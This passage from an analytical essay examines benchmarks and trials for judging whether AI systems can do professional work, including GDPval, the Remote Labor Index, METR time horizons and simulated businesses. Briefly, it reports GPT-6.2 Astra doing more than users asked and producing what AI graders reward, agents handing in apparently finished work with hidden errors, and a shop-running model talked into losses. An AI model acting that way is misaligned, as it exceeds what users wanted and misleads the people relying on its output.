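In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied a version of this method to a large part of the US economy. They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From the occupations with the highest total wages in each sector, they kept those in which at least 60% of the tasks were digital, weighting tasks by importance and frequency. This left 44 occupations, in which workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

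Professionals from these occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, wrote the tasks. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a deliverable that draws on the expert's real work. At least three people reviewed every task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and a typical one takes an expert about seven hours. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a pricing spreadsheet and find the relevant World Health Organization standards online. Because every occupation has the same number of tasks, the overall score doesn't reflect how many people work in each.

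Experts in each occupation graded a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. They ranked unlabelled deliverables and took over an hour on average for each comparison. Each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The blinding was imperfect, since OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. Human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so any single verdict is rather noisy.

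In the first results, from September 2025, graders judged 47.6% of the deliverables from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to be as good as the professional's or better, the highest share of any model tested. Claude still lost more than half of its comparisons outright, so it was somewhat worse than the professionals. Claude did best on appearance, such as slide layout, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost mainly because of bad formatting.

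Patwardhan and colleagues then tried to fix the formatting with a better prompt. They instructed GPT-5 to check its work for correctness, convert its files to images and inspect the layout, and avoid unusual characters and wordiness. The share of agents that looked at their own deliverables rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of GPT-5's PDFs disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Graders' preference for GPT-5's work rose by five percentage points.

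The model's weights had not changed, so the gain came entirely from using it better. That is a fair improvement in a functional test, because a client would reject a PDF full of black squares. The prompt also asked for checks on correctness, so better formatting may not explain all of the five points. But a gap of about five points between two models could come from their instructions, and some graders may reward an attractive document that contains a mistake. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) complain that little is known about how graders were led to judge as a paying customer would, rather than by superficial qualities.

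A system can save experts time well before it matches them. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who tries the model, checks the result, and does the task without it if the result is unsatisfactory. Suppose the expert tries the model only once, checking takes *c* hours, doing the task takes *h* hours, and the model's result is good enough with probability *p*. Ignoring the model's running time, the expected time is *c* + (1 − *p*)*h*, so trying the model saves time on average whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*h*. If checking takes one hour and the task takes seven, the model has to succeed more than about 14% of the time. At a success rate of 47.6%, the expert would spend an average of about 4.7 hours per task. This arrangement still requires an expert who can recognise a bad result.

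As of February 2026, the highest GDPval score that Brand and Burnham found was 74%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. It won 60% of comparisons with professionals' work and tied 14%. With the same share of ties, work of equal quality would have scored 57%, so graders clearly preferred the model's work. The score predates GPT-6 Astra. Scores may rise as the tasks age. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of tasks are written from a point of view now in the past, such as one that asks for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a newer model with web access can look up what happened.

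The company Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, on the public tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro judges pairs of AI deliverables, and the results become Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. This ranks models cheaply, but it involves no human deliverables, so it can't establish whether any model matches a professional.

### The Remote Labor Index

GDPval's experts wrote tasks for the benchmark, whereas the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for paying clients. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and paid them $41 on average for each sample of past work. After a long review, and with some projects added from other sources, the final collection had 240 projects. Each includes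 the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. One project was a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations of its features, and another was an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular group of instruments.

The projects took more than 6,000 hours and cost about $144,000 in total. The average project took 28.9 hours, but a few very long ones raise that figure, and half took 11.5 hours or less. The median price was $200.

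The main measure is the *automation rate*, the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's deliverable at least as good as the paid professional's. Evaluators give a 1 if the AI's work is so much worse than the professional's that a reasonable client would reject it, a 2 if it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and the client would accept it, and a 3 if it is also better overall. Grades of 2 and 3 count as successes. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Unlike GDPval's graders, the evaluators know which deliverable is the professional's, so any bias for or against AI can affect the score.

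According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, three evaluators grade each deliverable by majority vote, and evaluators agree 94.4% of the time. Agreement on GDPval is much lower, at 71%, but evaluators can agree more easily on RLI because almost every deliverable fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree about 95% of the time.

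At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 projects out of 240. Scale Labs classifies 45.6% of failures as poor quality, including "child-like" images and models, and 35.7% as incomplete, such as videos that stopped early. In February 2026 the highest rate was about 4%. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

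Some articles give Fable 5's result as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had graded only 218 of its projects before the US government restricted access to the model, and that its rate would be 14.6% if it had failed all the others. These figures fit 35 successes out of 218. The later 15.8% fits 38 out of 240, so Fable 5 apparently succeeded on three of the remaining 22 projects. (Scale Labs writes that it scores models on only the 230 projects it keeps private, but the scores on its leaderboard fit fractions of 240.)

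With so few projects, chance matters. If the projects are treated as a random sample from a larger pool of similar work, the usual 95% margin of error for a rate *p* measured on *n* projects is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For 38 successes out of 240, the margin is about 4.6 percentage points either way, so Fable 5's rate on the larger pool could plausibly be from 11% to 20%. The margin accounts only for chance in which projects were sampled, not for evaluators' mistakes or differences between the selection and freelance work in general.

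The newer models also had more time and better tools. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The July agents had up to 24 hours, a graphics processor when they needed one, and a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional applications. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, the harnesses programmers use every day. A second agent also criticised each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic accepted it or the money ran out.

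Better models and better harnesses therefore both contributed to the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%, but the published scores don't show how much each contributed. Extra time and software alone were evidently not enough, because Claude Opus 4.5 already had more of both when it scored only about 4%. Comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 is fairer, since both ran in the July harness, but Fable 5 had a spending limit of $150 per project instead of $50. The Center for AI Safety justified the higher limit by Fable 5's higher price per token.

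Scores have since risen much further. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on a Dutch news site, reports the leaderboard of 10 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra with 20.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 17.9%. Fable 5.2 succeeded on 99 of the 240 projects, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. Its lead is far too large to be due to chance, but second and third place differ by a single project.

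The Center for AI Safety says that the best score has been doubling every three months. That fits the rise from 2.5% to 41.3%, which is about four doublings in a little over a year. Welingelichte Kringen points out that the trend can't continue for long, because two more doublings would take the score past 100%. The article lists audio work, logos and advertisements, reports, and finding and organising data among the kinds of work that AI does best. The hardest projects are still those with many files that have to fit together, such as a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side.

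The automation rate counts a $20 logo and a $10,000 animation equally. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also define *autoflation*, the percentage by which the cost of all the projects falls if the client uses the cheapest successful method for each:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful costs) / (sum of the human costs)

Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for one project and $1,000 for another, and an AI can complete only the cheaper one, for $50. The automation rate is 50%, but the total cost falls from $1,200 to $1,050, so autoflation is 12.5%. Even that overstates the savings, because the formula leaves out what the client spent on the failed attempt and on checking both results. These costs can be significant, since Fable 5's spending limit of $150 was three-quarters of the price of the median project.

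Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing it with an AI judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. The researchers adjusted the judge until its average on four earlier systems matched the human result of about 3%, then applied it to newer models. It gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators had found 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, it gave 18.8%, while human evaluators had found 8.33%.

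One brief, for example, asked for pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive one from an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and malformed. An evaluator can discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right program, and AI agents are still weak at operating such programs. The AI judge did rank the AI systems in nearly the right order, so such a judge can help to track progress. But a claim that a system matches professionals needs human graders, at least for work of this kind.

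### Why the scores differ so much

A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Professionals wrote its 480 tasks for the company Mercor. In a typical task, the agent has to determine whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law. It has to find the relevant documents in a file system that also contains duplicates, half-finished projects and another client's papers. About 90% of the answers are text, and an AI model checks them against a list of facts.

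In February 2026, the top scores on these three benchmarks ranged from 4% to 74%. The table draws mainly on Brand and Burnham's comparison.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the tasks came from | Experts in 44 occupations | Experts in three professions | Past freelance projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Usual output | Documents and spreadsheets | Text | Images, video, audio, 3D models |
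| Who grades | Professionals, mostly blind | An AI model with a checklist | People who know which work is human |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Project length can't be the main reason for the pattern, though Brand and Burnham use it to explain part of the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, yet its top score was less than half of GDPval's. The Center for AI Safety found in July that success rates on the Remote Labor Index do not fall as projects get longer. The models still couldn't do some work that is quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours. Time is a better guide to difficulty within coding, where harder tasks tend to take people longer.

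The type of file seems to matter more. Models have done far better with text than with video or 3D design, and the Remote Labor Index contains a lot of video and 3D work because its evaluators must be able to see or hear the result. Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end programming, for instance, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on the study's web platform.

The way the tasks were chosen also affects the level of the scores. Mercor's reviewers used language models to make the APEX-Agents tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham can't tell how much this made the tasks differ from ordinary professional work. A score of 30% is therefore a poor estimate of how much of a lawyer's work a model can do. For GDPval, the main filter removed tasks that looked too simple, such as those that would take five minutes.

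The two benchmarks also have different standards for success. A GDPval deliverable fails if the grader likes the professional's even slightly better. On the Remote Labor Index, slightly less polished work can pass if it satisfies the brief equally well and a reasonable client would accept it. If anything, its standard is looser on small differences in quality, so the difference in standards probably doesn't explain why its scores are so much lower than GDPval's.

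A system's test scores can change even when its model name stays the same. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that when Anthropic re-released Fable 5, its score on Mercor's separate software benchmark, APEX-SWE, was about 10 points lower than in June. Anthropic had added a safety filter, which sometimes misclassified harmless coding requests as attacks and passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Scores on professional-services tasks hardly changed. An employer choosing a system for programming would need the later score.

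### What self-contained tasks leave out

Brand and Burnham argue that even very high scores on these benchmarks would not establish that AI can automate a profession, because the tasks are too self-contained. The system receives one complete set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. People at work often have to find out what a client really wants, revise a draft after hearing objections, and take account of the firm's policies and strategy. They also aren't given a folder with exactly the files they need. APEX-Agents does give the system a messy folder of files, but otherwise has the same limitation.

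Patwardhan and colleagues, who created GDPval, largely accept that it doesn't cover all of office work. They exclude tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people, and they found that models did worse when the instructions left out some of the context. Working out what to do is part of the job, so a benchmark that supplies this context leaves part of the job untested.

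Brand and Burnham therefore expect high-scoring systems to change jobs before eliminating them. Workers would spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers who use coding agents already do. This forecast depends on how easily the parts of a job can be separated, which a benchmark of separate deliverables doesn't measure. A firm that can give all the client meetings to one employee and the drafting to a machine may need fewer people, even though the machine can't do anybody's whole job. The firm will save less if the person who drafts a contract needs to have been at the negotiation.

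The objection is weaker for freelance work. Someone who buys a logo online usually sends a short brief and receives a file, so the Remote Labor Index comes close to testing the whole transaction. It leaves out tutoring, customer service and other work that requires contact with the client. The 41.3% is a share of the benchmark's projects, not of all remote work.

Epoch AI has since tried a more realistic test on its own staff's work. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) collected tasks that staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held the models to the standards they expect of colleagues. The models had to gather context and use tools as the staff do. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came top, satisfying an average of 65% of the grading criteria. This score can't be compared directly with an automation rate, because a research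 plan that meets two-thirds of the criteria may still be unusable if it addresses the wrong question.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch repeated the exercise with six newer models, including the two that scored highest on its general index of AI capabilities. None of them met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch is a single small research organisation, and its work is probably harder to automate than most office work. But Fable 5.2, one of the six, matched or beat the freelancers on 99 of 240 projects, so success on many separate commissions evidently doesn't guarantee acceptable work inside an organisation.

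## Testing whether a system can hold a job

Working inside an organisation is probably harder for AI systems than completing separate commissions, partly because an employee's assignments are connected. A promise to a client in March limits what the firm can do in April, and an error in one spreadsheet spreads to others that use it. Tests of functional AGI therefore need to cover longer stretches of work and involve other people.

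### What a job requires beyond finished work

Suppose a manager asks a new analyst to find out why sales fell in the north. The manager might want a page for the board or a case for closing a branch, and the analyst has to ask which. Two weeks later, the manager decides the real problem is one large customer. The analyst should then drop half the plan but keep the data that still matter. Sales staff may answer questions slowly or leave out their own mistakes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, similarly describes ordinary work as having tasks that may be unclear, goals that may change along the way, and results that people may disagree about afterwards.

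A system can be very good at hard problems and still do badly at a job. The blogger TheZvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely difficult problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. It often does more than asked, and it seems very good at producing what an AI grader would reward. This is one reviewer's impression, though most of the users whose feedback he had seen were also unhappy with the model.

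The analyst also has to notice when a total doesn't match the accounts, before the manager relies on it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in OpenAI's own research work, apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct. A hidden mistake is usually worse than an open failure, because somebody has to find it first. The analyst has to keep this up for months, remembering which figures turned out to be wrong and which colleague knows about the northern branches. Whether a machine needs real learning for that, or only good notes, is a separate question.

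### Reliability over many steps

If a month's accounts take 20 steps, and a system gets each step right 95% of the time with independent errors, it will finish without an error in only about 36% of months. To do so in 90% of months, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

Checking and retrying can help a great deal. Suppose that a check after each step catches a fraction *d* of errors and never rejects correct work, and that the system gets one more attempt whenever the check finds an error. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the step ends correctly with probability

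*p* + (1 − *p*)*dp*

The first term covers steps that are right immediately. The second covers steps that go wrong, fail the check and then succeed on the second attempt. With *p* = 0.95, the results are:

| Share of errors the check catches | One step ends correctly | All 20 steps end correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Half | 97.4% | 59% |
| Four-fifths | 98.8% | 79% |
| All | 99.75% | 95% |

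The timing of the check matters. With a perfect check only at the end, and up to three attempts at the whole job, the system would produce correct accounts about 74% of the time and might have to carry out 60 steps. With a perfect check after every step, it would need about 21 attempts at individual steps on average and would succeed 95% of the time. The check also has to come before any action the system can't undo, such as paying a supplier.

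Real errors are often not independent. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks and always failed on another third. Retrying helps only with the remaining third. If half of the errors in the accounting example recurred on every attempt, perhaps because the system had misunderstood a tax rule, even a perfect check would raise the chance of correct accounts only to about 60%. But the check would still reveal the failure, so the system could ask a colleague.

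Errors can also cluster in time, which makes the 36% too pessimistic. If all the mistakes happened in a few unusual months, most months would be free of errors even though the average step still succeeded 95% of the time. Detecting clusters requires recording complete runs of the job, because the average score for single steps is the same whether or not errors cluster.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures how AI agents' success rates change as tasks get longer. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which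 the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%, and the *80% time horizon* is the shorter length at which it is 80%. Both horizons refer to how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily run for two hours.

A simple case shows how the two horizons are related. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long. With a 50% horizon of *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

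*h* / (*h* + *t*)

If *h* is 16 hours, the agent completes four-hour tasks 80% of the time and one-hour tasks 94% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it would have to stick to tasks of about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them accurately. An employer who can't check every piece of work would care more about the horizons at higher success rates than about the 50% horizon that news reports usually quote.

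The rule roughly fits Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from early 2026. In METR's tests, its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, and its 80% horizon was about four hours, according to the writer Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. But METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used then. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model can't do, and the best models had begun to solve some of its hardest ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, Lee gives METR's confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. The human times for long tasks were also uncertain, because when METR (2026) introduced this set of tasks, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

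METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand, and the human times for the longest tasks are again estimates. The title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". For a claim that needs a fairly precise number, the 12 hours of Opus 4.6, with its wide interval, is safer, but newer models can clearly do more.

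A system with a horizon of a week may not be able to do an employee's job for a week. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelance contractors, who know little about the project, so an experienced employee might do the same task much faster. METR also gives its agents clear goals that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

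Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists further differences, most of which METR had itself pointed out. The agents in the original tests didn't have to work with or compete against anyone, seldom had to conserve a scarce resource, and rarely faced tasks where a mistake had serious consequences. Witkin concludes that the chart is almost no help in predicting whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because a system that can't finish a well-defined two-hour task would probably struggle with a vague one, and a long horizon is good evidence that a system can do one part of some jobs.

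METR's November update also tested judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. However, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Apparently a design can be close to acceptable without being one METR would want to use.

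### Simulated companies and small businesses

Researchers can use a simulated workplace to test how an agent deals with colleagues and the consequences of its actions without risking a real company. In *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a team led by Frank Xu simulated a small software company with internal websites, documents and coworkers, each coworker played by a language model. The agent browses the web, writes code, runs programs and messages the coworkers. *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a later benchmark based on it, describes the original company's services for managing projects, storing code, chatting and sharing files. Each task in *TheAgentCompany* has several checkpoints, so an agent that completes only some of them gets partial credit.

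The best agent completed 30% of the tasks without help and generally failed at the harder ones that take many steps. That result is old, and current models would probably do much better, so it's mainly useful for showing what such a test can include. Partial credit can be misleading in a claim about jobs. An agent that finds the right file, calculates the right figure and sends it to the wrong person may pass most of the checkpoints, but its manager still doesn't have the figure. Simulated coworkers may also be easier to deal with than real ones, who forget to reply and disagree with each other.

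Other simulations test whether a system can keep a small business going. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had agents operate a simulated vending machine. Each task was simple, so failures would mostly reveal a lack of *long-term coherence*, the ability to keep acting sensibly over a long period. The agents' performance often got worse as a run went on.

In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a more recent and considerably harder test, one agent runs 20 vending machines at factories, campuses, homes, shops and offices for 180 simulated days. It starts with 40,000 yuan and chooses from 1,372 products. Orders take three days to reach a shared warehouse, and somebody then has to visit the machines to fill them. A visit costs 35 yuan per machine, so restocking all 20 in a day costs 700 yuan, nearly nine times their combined daily rent. Stock expires after 30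 or 90 days, and the fine for selling an expired item is 1,000 yuan. The agent has to work out demand for each product from its sales, and it has a notebook for its plans and findings. Its score is the cash it ends with plus the cost of its unexpired stock.

Shi and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash. Four of the five earned less than a rule-based inventory control program. The models had trouble choosing actions that were possible, managing the inventory they had committed to, and using feedback to improve their policies. Their ranking also changed when Shi and colleagues divided each model's returns by its running cost.

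The comparison with a rule-based program is useful because an employer could buy such a program instead of a language model, and it could be the better choice without understanding customers. But this simulation rewards good stock control almost exclusively, and it includes no complaints to answer or staff to manage. Shi and colleagues based demand on six months of sales from 99 real machines, and their demand model reproduced total sales in a later test period to within 0.7%. But they chose the profit margins and customers' sensitivity to prices themselves, and did not check customers' reactions to prices or weather against real data. An agent with a clever pricing policy might therefore do better or worse in a real business than in the simulation.

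In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model managed stock, prices and customers' requests. It found suppliers for unusual products, but it also sold goods below cost and let employees talk it into discounts, and the shop lost money. The model is long out of date, but the employees' behaviour is still the more interesting part of the experiment, because real customers look for weaknesses that a simulation's designers may not think of.

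### Hiring a system for a trial period

A more direct test is to hire the system. In the *economic Turing test*, often credited to Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann, an employer contracts a worker for one or three months and learns only afterwards whether it was a person or a machine. Mann prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI, and according to the online summary *Economic Turing Test*, his threshold for it is that machines can pass the test for 50% of jobs, weighted by money. This weighting settles how to count occupations, which OpenAI's Charter leaves open, and gives well-paid work more influence than a simple count of jobs would.

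The test still needs a clear standard for passing. An employer might not realise that a worker is a machine but still be disappointed with the work, as employers sometimes are with people. A fairer version would place people and machines in similar jobs and ask each manager, before revealing which is which, whether they would keep the worker at the same pay. The managers would also log serious mistakes and the time they spent supervising.

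*How to test for artificial general intelligence*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposes a shorter trial called the Turing-AGI Test. A judge designs several days of computer-based work, which can begin with training. For example, the candidate might learn to be a call-centre operator and then take calls, with ongoing feedback. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. Because the judge chooses the job, a developer can't easily prepare the system for it. A few days is long enough to test whether the system responds to training and correction, but too short to test whether it will still follow a correction three months later.

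Even a long trial may not show that serious mistakes are rare. If they occurred in 5% of working months, a system would have about a 5% chance of getting through 59 independent months without one. An employer who wants to be 95% confident that the rate is lower therefore needs at least 59 months without a serious mistake, or 20 placements of three months each. A developer could run the placements at the same time, but 20 copies in nearly identical offices would probably share weaknesses, so the placements should be in different firms.

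Keeping the trial blind for months would also be difficult. Colleagues could identify a machine if it answered in seconds at three in the morning, and they might expect to meet it on a video call. The organisers could delay its messages, but this would remove one of the advantages an employer would be paying for. They should also tell colleagues beforehand that some contractors may be machines, which makes people look for signs. The best practical option may be a partly blind trial, in which a manager outside the team judges the work from records.

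### Evidence from real workplaces

AI companies use their own systems more heavily than almost anyone else, and some now publish figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers agents that work on assignments from its research staff. TechRadar reports that between March and October 2026, the share of assignments that agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for two- to four-hour assignments and from 13% to 35% for four- to eight-hour ones. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing software to serve models to users.

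These are real assignments, but the staff chose which ones to delegate. OpenAI warns that the staff may have changed their choices as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The figures understate the improvement if the staff began to delegate harder work, and overstate it if they learned to avoid the agents' weaknesses.

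Naam uses data from OpenAI, and similar data from Google, to argue that METR's horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Even after Naam allowed for vague instructions and faulty tools, OpenAI's agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. At Google the figure was about nine minutes. Projections from METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from measuring time differently, since an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. Even after adjusting for the full factor of ten, the projections would still be three or four times as long. OpenAI's agents also complete nearly half of the assignments that take two to four hours, so their biggest problem in ordinary work may be failing too often at short tasks.

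METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the company's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. The scores of Anthropic's models on an index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Naam cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it.

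The figures of 12 and 1.9 measure different things, but the contrast is still a good reason not to treat individual productivity as a measure of what a whole company produces. The 12 came from informal polls and interviews, and people may overestimate how long the work would have taken them without AI. Even an accurate figure could have a modest effect overall. If AI made half of a project 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times as fast:

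1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

This is only an illustration, and METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress.

A claim that AI replaces workers could mean that it helps a worker, takes over some tasks or leaves a post unfilled. If ten analysts each spend 30% of their time writing reports, a system that makes the writing easier helps all ten. If the system writes the reports and each analyst spends only 5% of their time checking them, it has taken over a task and saved the equivalent of two and a half analysts' time. The firm may still keep all ten and accept more clients. A post goes unfilled only if an analyst quits, the others can take on the remaining work, and the firm decides not to hire a replacement.

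OpenAI's evidence is mostly about the first two. In its survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team for three months to keep the best coding agents. Taken literally, this means six people with agents are about as valuable as ten without them. But the respondents work for the company that sells the agents, and no team had to make the trade. OpenAI has also continued to recruit. TechRadar reports that work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, partly through new hires. Agents' success rates therefore don't measure how many jobs are lost. A study of employment would have to track hiring and vacancies at firms that use AI heavily and compare them with those at similar firms that don't.

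### Miessler's AI employee

Miessler predicts an AI employee that would join a firm and work with its team as a person does, for a fraction of the cost. Products sold in late 2026 can do parts of this, such as reading a company's handbook, accepting an assignment in a chat and returning finished work. Showing that a product can do all of it well enough to keep a job for months would require much stronger evidence than a list of features. The available evidence, including the trial at Epoch AI that Hong reported, mostly suggests that current products can't.

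By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running 16 or more. A person who divides work among agents and checks the results is more like a manager using software than a colleague of an AI employee. The researchers say they are still better than the agents at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and writing.

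The cost is less certain than Miessler suggests. At OpenAI's customer prices, the median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day in October. OpenAI also reports 5.7 eight-hour agent days per researcher per day. If both figures describe the same typical researcher, an agent day costs about $420, or roughly $105,000 for 250 days, which isn't a small fraction of most office salaries. But an agent may do more work than a person in eight hours, and a simpler job may not need such an expensive model. The deadline for Miessler's prediction is the end of 2027.

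### Ability and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone. If a company announced tomorrow that it had built AGI, they say, this would have no immediate consequences for businesses or governments. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon, whose explosion was unmistakable and which quickly affected the war. AI has no such threshold, and it changes the economy only when organisations adopt it. Adoption requires useful products, trained staff, new ways of organising work, and suitable laws and norms. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to spread.

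Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a definition of AGI based on economic effects sets a standard that changes over time. When machines make some kind of work cheap, it loses part of its economic value and people move to other work. A system that outperforms people at most valuable work today might not after the economy adjusts. And since the effects depend on how people use a system, they can't be determined in advance from the system's own properties. They think people will be able to identify the transformative system only in retrospect.

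Companies have reasons to adopt a system slowly even when it performs well, which is a good argument against forecasting unemployment from a test score. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* makes this point about Claude Mythos Preview, whose record on METR's chart would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over their work.

But a system's ability can be tested before it is widely adopted. A clinical trial can establish that a drug works before any doctor outside the trial prescribes it. Similarly, 20 firms could establish that a system can hold a bookkeeper's job while every other firm still employs people. Nilsson accepted this when he relaxed his employment test to require only that a machine be capable of a job. Changes in the job are also less of a problem if the claim specifies a reference worker and a year, as Miessler's did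 in 2025. A system that can do the work of a 2022 bookkeeper can still do that work after bookkeepers have moved on to other duties.

Some obstacles are hard to classify as either limits of the system or barriers to adoption. If a law requires a human signature on the accounts, that is a barrier to adoption. If the system fails because nobody wrote down how the office handles late invoices, the failure is at least partly the system's, since a new employee would have asked. A fair trial should give the system the access and legal permission a person would have, and leave it to find out the rest.

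## Measuring how efficiently a system learns something new

Trials of office work measure what a system can do, regardless of whether it learned the work recently or its developers built the ability in. Technical AGI is an ability to learn, so a test of it must also consider how the system became good at the task.

Suppose two systems learn a card game that is new to both, and each ends up winning 90% of its matches. One needed 20 practice rounds and the other needed 10,000. Anyone who just wants a strong opponent could use either. But if the next task were negotiating with suppliers, the slower learner would run out of suppliers to practice with long before it became competent.

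Counting practice rounds isn't enough to measure how efficiently a system learns. A system that picks up a card game quickly may have already trained on hundreds of similar games, leaving it little to learn. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence accounts for learning only indirectly, while François Chollet's 2019 definition is about learning itself.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

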